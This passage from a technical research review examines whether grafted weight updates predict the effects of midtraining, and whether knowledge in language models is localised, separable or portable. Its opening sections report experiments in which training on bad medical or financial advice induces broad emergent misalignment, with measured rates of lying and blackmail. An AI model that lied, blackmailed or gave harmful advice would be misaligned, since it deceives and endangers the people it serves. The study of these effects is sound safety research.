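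Results on other measures were mixed. On a test of whether good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations, the graft and the midtrained model both scored 98.0 after SFT, compared with 94.6 for the control. But the share of consistently aligned answers under pressure rose from 90.0% to 98.1% in the graft and fell to 86.2% in the midtrained model. The midtrained model also lied less often than the control (14.7% compared with 21.3%), while the graft lied slightly more often (22.7%). The lying test had only 75 questions per model, so the difference between the midtrained model and the control is five answers.

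There seems to be no simple correction for these errors, because the ratio of the real effect to the graft's effect varied. It was 39% for expression in Qwen, and for blackmail in Nemotron it was 15% after SFT and 28% after reinforcement learning. Grafts might still rank several sets of documents correctly, as merged models often do for data mixtures, but each of these experiments used only one set. To measure a correlation, researchers would have to put many sets of documents through both procedures.

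### When the scaling coefficient has to be tuned

The grafts of beliefs and values used a scaling coefficient of 1 in these comparisons, which was not enough for emergent misalignment. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on conversations that contained bad medical or financial advice and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model. They compared this grafted model with a post-trained model trained directly on the same conversations, using eight harmless questions unrelated to the advice. Here the graft is meant to predict the result of direct training rather than midtraining.

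| Training data | Trained directly | Graft, α = 1 | Graft, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 15.0% misaligned | 0.13% | 15.8% (α = 3) |
| Financial advice | 17.0% misaligned | 0% | 12.2% (α = 2.5) |

A researcher who grafted the update at its ordinary strength (α = 1) would have concluded that the data were safe. The update was slightly larger than the one from direct training, so the result wasn't due to a small update, and three times as much training still produced no misalignment at this strength. Nutter and colleagues suggest that the update needs extra strength because they trained it on one set of weights and used it on another. They saw this need only with conversational data. At α = 2.5 to 3, about 90% of the grafted models' answers were still coherent, whereas increasing the strength of direct training soon made answers incoherent.

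These results show that the base model's update is enough to produce broad misalignment in the post-trained model, but they are much weaker evidence that grafting can predict how much misalignment will occur. As α increased, the medical graft's misalignment rate rose from almost zero to 15.8%, so some value of α would have matched almost any true rate in that range. If a researcher chooses α after seeing the true rate, a match doesn't show that grafting could have predicted it.

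For the medical data, the graft and the directly trained model had similar distributions of alignment scores and similar rates on individual questions, as well as similar overall rates. A single coefficient cannot be adjusted separately for each of the eight questions, so this agreement suggests that the graft reproduces the same kind of misalignment.

A fair test would choose α on one dataset and use the same value on another. The published results suggest that the grafts might do poorly on such a test. At every coefficient in the sweep, the financial graft was less misaligned than the directly trained model, peaking at about 12%. With the grafts at their best settings, medical advice also appeared more harmful than financial advice, which is the wrong order, although the differences were only a few points.

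The right coefficient also depends on what one wants to predict. Predicting emergent misalignment required a coefficient above 1, while the midtraining comparisons, which overstated the effects, would need one below 1. With the false claims, raising the coefficient quickly broke the model. A smaller coefficient could probably bring the Qwen graft's expression down from 72 to the real model's 46, but it probably wouldn't correct the maths score. The update lowers that score from 82 to 65, so weakening the update should move the score back toward 82, but the midtrained model scored 92.

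## What successful transfer shows about modular knowledge

A graft can install a belief as firmly as midtraining does and still be a poor guide to how the midtrained model behaves, because post-training affects both the belief and whatever is connected to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a belief is stored in its own separate part of the network. But "modular" can mean at least three things, and successful transfer supports them to different degrees.

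### Localised, separable and portable

Let Δ be the weight difference that finetuning produces, A(θ) a model's score on the behaviour it was finetuned for, and B(θ) its score on any other behaviour.

- Knowledge is localised if it sits in few weights, so that a small selection of them is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.
- Knowledge is separable if one can change it without changing the rest, so that B(θ_base + Δ) ≈ B(θ_base) for every other behaviour.
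- Knowledge is portable if it works in another host, so that A(θ_host + Δ) − A(θ_host) ≈ A(θ_ft) − A(θ_base).

Each property can hold without the other two. Take a model that computes

y = c · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

with all three weights equal to 1. Finetuning doubles the response to x₁ by raising c to 2. The change sits in a single weight, but it also doubles the response to x₂, so it is not separable. It is not portable either, because in a host with w₁ = 0 it leaves the response to x₁ at zero.

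Now take a model that computes

y = (a₁ + … + a₁₀₀₀) · relu(x) + (b₁ + … + b₁₀₀₀) · relu(−x)

Finetuning adds 0.001 to every a. This raises the slope for positive inputs by 1 and doesn't affect negative inputs, so the change is separable. But changing only a few of the weights has little effect, and in a network whose a's and b's are swapped, the same change would affect negative inputs instead.

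Subtraction in CLIP resembles this second case. With ViT-B/32, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 48.4% to 24.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%. The subtraction changed weights throughout the network, and similar vectors harmed a separately pretrained CLIP model when researchers added them without aligning them first.

Adding the chat vector to Chinese and Korean versions of Llama 2 enabled them to hold a conversation, but it also made the Chinese models answer in English. The chat ability was therefore transferable but not separable from other behavior. The method did not require the ability to be confined to a few weights.

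### The argument from a successful graft

An argument from transfer to modular knowledge needs evidence for all three properties. It can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Grafting a part of the finetuned weights into the base model restores the behaviour.
2. Grafting the remaining weights does not.
3. The graft leaves other behaviour unchanged.
4. The graft also works in another host.

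Therefore, that part is a module that holds the knowledge.

A small part that met all four conditions could reasonably be called a module. But most experiments have tested only one or two of the conditions on the same graft. Layer swapping came fairly close for mathematical skill, but the part that kept the maths expert's gains made up 25 of the expert's 32 layers.

### When many places work

The first premise shows only that a part is sufficient, and often several different grafts suffice. In the film experiments, using finetuned weights at either the actor's name or the last word was sometimes enough to retrieve the co-star. Copying spans of reasoning-trained layers into OLMo helped at 10 of 13 positions.

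*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reexamines a method for making a language model more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, and selects the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. It then shifts those heads' outputs in the direction that separates true from false.

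With these shifts, the selected heads worked far better than randomly chosen ones. That looks like good evidence that truthfulness is localised. But the shifts came from the same activations as the selection, so they may simply have been worse for the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. If o is the combined output of a layer's heads and W its output matrix, the edited layer adds

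Wo + (a · o)Wb

to the residual stream. Training adjusts the vectors a and b to favour true answers over false ones, and b must be zero for every head outside the chosen set.

The best edits to 16 random heads often worked as well as the best edits to the 16 selected heads, and about as well as finetuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the unrestricted finetuning, though none of the five heads had stood out in the classifier test. Editing a single head can therefore control a behaviour almost perfectly even if that head isn't where the model represents the behaviour.

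This result comes from one behaviour in one model with seven billion weights, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. It applies most directly to edits that researchers optimise for a location, including optimised masks. Weights copied unchanged from an ordinary finetuning run were not trained to work alone, so their success is better evidence, though other parts might have worked equally well.

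### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Facts learned in pretraining allow a more direct comparison between location and editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two measurements on the same facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights and 28 layers.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the researchers first run the model normally and save its activations. They then add random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which in this example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Finally, they repeat the noisy run with some of the saved activations restored. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

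(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

Hase and colleagues restored the feedforward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect over all tokens.

They edited facts with ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to one feedforward matrix. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 of GPT-J partly because causal tracing showed large average effects in the early layers. The rewrite score measures how much an edit raises the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

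A fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well edits at that layer worked. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was slightly negative (−0.13), whereas it should be positive if editing works best where a fact is stored. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

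ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between that layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Averaged over these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance. Even then, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

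Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a fact but only some do. Suppose three layers add 0.5, 3 and 0.5 to the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one. Causal tracing would identify the middle layer. But subtracting 5 at any of the three changes the margin from 4 to −1, so an edit can override the fact without changing the layer that stores it. Finding where a fact is stored is therefore a different problem from finding where to edit it, though they still consider tracing informative about where activations carry a fact. Their tests covered short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights.

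Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, partly confirmed this result but also found limits to it. They edited facts in three models with seven to nine billion weights by finetuning only certain components at a time. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than finetuning the whole model.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the layers that retrieve a fact. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the feedforward layers where accuracy rose quickly. Edits to these layers held up better than other edits when the sport was asked for in a multiple-choice question instead of the sentence used for training. They were also harder to undo: when the researchers retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the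 edited facts, the true answers for the other half returned more slowly or not at all.

The two studies are compatible if they measure different kinds of success. An edit almost anywhere can change the answer to one prompt, but changing what the model retrieves for other prompts may require editing the right layers. Localisation may therefore help, but the evidence is for groups of whole layers, which are much larger than a module for one fact.

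Later results vary with the model and the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored in one fixed place, rewording the question should not change the layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing results across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

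In an editor for Gemma 3 that handles both images and text, choosing layers by tracing instead of always using the last three raised the success rate only from 94.8% to 95.2%. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger gain on a stricter test of generalisation, from 70.9% to 75.0%, but slightly worse results on a stricter test of side effects. Tracing can help to choose a layer, but its success in one model is little evidence that it will work in another.

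### When the remaining weights fail

In the film experiments, the model almost never produced the right co-star unless it had finetuned weights at the actor's name or the last word. But mixing weights can disrupt a model's predictions in general, as Nief and colleagues acknowledge, so the failure may not show where the fact was stored.

A control could test this by using the same pattern of mixed weights and asking about films the base model had learned about in pretraining. If those answers also disappeared, the mixture would have damaged retrieval in general. If they survived, it would be more likely that the missing weights contain the new fact.

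Whether a part of the network is necessary also depends on how the prompt is worded, since a part that seems necessary for one wording may have a substitute in another. When Nief and colleagues included the film's title in the prompt, using finetuned weights at both the title and the last word worked better than using them at the last word alone. Finetuned weights at the title were not enough by themselves, but they evidently helped.

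### How much other behaviour researchers test

No experiment can check every other behaviour. If researchers test ten randomly chosen behaviours and none changes, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the graft affects fewer than 26% of all behaviours. With a hundred unaffected behaviours, the limit falls to 3%. Most of the experiments above tested far fewer than a hundred behaviours, and researchers did not choose those behaviours at random.

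The choice of scaling coefficient in the CLIP subtraction experiments guaranteed that the ImageNet score would stay stable, so that score is weak evidence that the knowledge is separable. Vectors can also damage a seemingly unrelated skill. For example, Morrison and colleagues' coding and safety vectors made a model worse at science.

The apparent success of an edit also depends on how the model is asked for the fact. In Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, an edited model could still choose the old answer even though it no longer gave that answer in an ordinary sentence. The edit would appear to have replaced the fact if tested only with ordinary sentences, although it had changed only one way of retrieving it.

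### What the host contributes

Successfully transferring a skill between models with the same ancestor is weak evidence that the skill is a self-contained module, because the receiving model may already contain most of what the skill needs. In the entity-tracking experiments, for example, finetuning seemed mainly to strengthen a mechanism that the base model already had. Prakash and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who similarly found that finetuning rarely alters existing abilities in small, artificially constructed transformers.

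*PACT* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about CLIP. It argues that task vectors don't fully capture a model's knowledge of a task, because some of the weights that matter most hardly change during finetuning. It calls these weights "load-bearing walls". Adding a second task's vector can damage them, and the first task's vector would not reveal the conflict.

To find such weights, they took the 30% of weights in each layer that finetuning on task A had changed least. From these, they kept the 30% to which A's loss was most sensitive. They then kept only those that task B's vector changed unusually strongly, which left fewer than 2% of all weights. The next table shows accuracy on task A in ViT-B/16 after changes to these weights or to control sets of the same size. The perturbation was 30 times B's update.

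| Task A (task B) | Finetuned | Selected weights reset to base values | Selected weights perturbed | Insensitive weights perturbed | Random weights perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models (scenes) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 5.0% | 77.9% | 70.6% |
| Traffic signs (digits) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 28.0% | 93.4% | 90.5% |
| Food (flowers) | 89.6% | 89.6% | 55.3% | 84.0% | 83.2% |

Resetting the selected weights to their base values did no harm, so the task didn't need the changes finetuning had made there. It still depended on the weights' pretrained values. The knowledge or machinery in these weights is localised but not separable, since an update for another task can ruin it.

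The size of the damage is less informative, because Shi and colleagues chose the weights for their sensitivity, so a large perturbation was bound to do harm, and ordinary merging doesn't multiply updates by 30. A more realistic test added both task vectors at normal strength and then reset only the selected weights. This raised accuracy on task A by 0.7 to 2.3 points in the five pairs they highlight. For car models, adding the scene vector had lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and the reset recovered 9% of this loss. For traffic signs merged with digits, it recovered 23%, so in both cases most of the interference came from elsewhere.

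Another test removed directions instead of individual weights. Shi and colleagues took the 15 strongest input directions of each pretrained matrix, excluded whatever overlapped with the task's own update, and made the finetuned model ignore what remained of them. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 1.9% on traffic signs and from 96.8% to 7.4% on house numbers. Removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

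Both scores are near chance, which suggests the model had stopped working altogether. The random directions came only from outside the 15 strongest, so the comparison mainly shows that strong directions matter more than weak ones. Showing that a task relies on its own directions would require removing the directions selected for one task and testing the model on another.

Filtering these directions out of other tasks' vectors before merging often helped. For 20 tasks in ViT-L/14, it raised average accuracy from 74.0% with plain addition to 83.0%, although in the smaller ViT-B/32 it lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 59.9%. The evidence supports a modest version of the paper's claim: a finetuned skill depends on pretrained weights that the task vector does not include, so transferring it to another model works only if that model has something equivalent.

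### Three explanations of transfer

Successful transfer has three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. Finetuning may create real modules. Small weight changes may instead have nearly linear effects around the base model, so that their effects add. Or the host model may already have the abilities, and the graft may only activate or adjust them.

| Explanation | Larger updates | Unrelated hosts | Combined facts |
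|---|---|---|---|
| Real modules | Strengthen their own behaviour and leave the rest alone | Work once the module's inputs and outputs match the host's | Survive, however many there are |
| Near-linearity | Interfere more as they grow | Fail, because the host's outputs depend on its weights differently | Survive if each update has little effect on the other facts' prompts |
| Capable host | Stop helping at the limit of the host's ability | Work if the host has the ability and the update can reach it | Survive if the host almost knew them |

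Larger updates interfere with each other more. In CLIP, weight disentanglement was strongest near the base model and broke down as scaling coefficients rose above 1. This is evidence against the idea that modules stay separate at any strength, and it is consistent with the model behaving almost linearly near its base weights. But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because the same task vectors worked less well in a linear approximation of CLIP.

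In unrelated hosts, weight differences added without alignment mostly failed or did harm, which permutation symmetry would lead one to expect under any of the three explanations. After alignment, the best method recovered a little over half of finetuning's gain. Near-linearity around one base model does not predict this recovery, because it describes only that model. The modular and capable-host explanations both allow it, but random updates failed in the THESEUS control, which suggests that the host's abilities are not enough without the donor's update.

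Real modules do worst when their facts are combined. When researchers merged separately trained updates, facts that the updates did not share often disappeared, and merging more updates lost more facts. Facts that the base model had nearly learned survived best, as the capable-host explanation predicts. Accuracy on tasks also falls as more tasks are combined. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with ViT-L/14, plain addition kept 88.7% of the individual models' accuracy with eight tasks, 84.0% with 14 and 78.1% with 20, though the larger sets also included different tasks.

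However, when a model learns that an actor starred in an invented film, the weight difference must supply that fact, because the host doesn't already contain it. The host supplies the means of retrieving it. For skills such as conversation or reasoning, the host appears to contribute more, since added skills worked poorly in models that lacked the underlying ability.

A combination of the last two explanations therefore fits the findings best. Weight differences contain information, rely on mechanisms the host model already has, and interfere little while they are small. Modules may still form in some cases. When weight updates were trained to have no effect on unrelated text, merging preserved separately learned facts much better. This shows that researchers can make a change more modular, but not that ordinary finetuning does so.

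### A modular change is not modular knowledge

Most transfer experiments move the change that finetuning made to the weights. Researchers can isolate this change because they kept a copy of the weights from before finetuning. If pretraining leaves a weight at 0.7 and finetuning raises it to 0.8, subtraction gives 0.1, regardless of the network's internal structure. Researchers have no similar record of how much each fact or skill learned in pretraining contributed to the 0.7, and all of them may have shaped that weight together.

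Finetuning is also a favourable case because it is usually brief, covers a narrow subject and starts from a network that already has useful features. Pretraining has to build those features, which many kinds of text share. The base model's knowledge could therefore be thoroughly entangled even if every later change were easy to remove.

Comparing the final weights of two pretraining runs, one with a certain text and one without it, would not isolate the text's effect, because the weights would also differ because of everything that training did differently afterwards. To learn whether pretrained knowledge is modular, researchers have to study the finished weights.

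### Taking pretrained weights apart

Parameter decomposition attempts this by writing a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, one should look for them there and not only in activations. An early version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), required too much compute for large networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the compute needed in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

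Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a stricter version to a complete language model. The model was small, with four layers and 67 million weights. They approximated each weight matrix W by a sum of rank-one matrices,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where each part c responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes in one direction, u_c. Such a part can have a nonzero entry in every cell of the matrix. Knowledge that is spread over all the individual weights may therefore still be localised in a single direction, and a mask that selects weights one at a time could miss it.

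A second network estimates each part's importance at each token as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Multiplying each part by a number m_c between g_c and 1 then tests the decomposition. A part with g_c = 1 stays as it is, while one with g_c = 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. Training rewards low importance values and requires the output to stay the same for any permitted choice of m_c.

Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. If two parts add 2 and −2 to an output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. A decomposition could even have a separate part for every training text that reproduces the model's answer to it, which would make it a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search for the combination of m_c that does the most damage, and train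 the parts to withstand it.

The result had about 10,000 active parts, and the model used an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each token. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts in place, 2.84 when the unimportant parts were randomly weakened, and between 2.94 and 3.02 when they were removed. The original model had already reached a loss in that last range after 8–12% of its pretraining. The few parts used at each token therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but miss a good deal of what it learned later.

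The decomposition also failed under a search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Some of these combinations therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they expect a better decomposition could be much more robust than this one.

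These results are the most direct evidence here that pretrained weights have some modular structure, but the method is not a neutral test because Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs and train the parts to be sparse. Success shows that a fairly sparse description exists, but not that it is the only one or that each part holds a recognisable piece of knowledge. Many parts do respond to coherent kinds of text, and those in attention layers typically span several heads.

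The researchers also changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing one part by hand, which is a first step toward testing separability. They did not move parts into another model, so the experiment provides no evidence about portability. They suggest applying the method to the weight difference from a finetuning run, which could show whether a task vector consists of new parts or mostly strengthens and weakens parts the base model already had.
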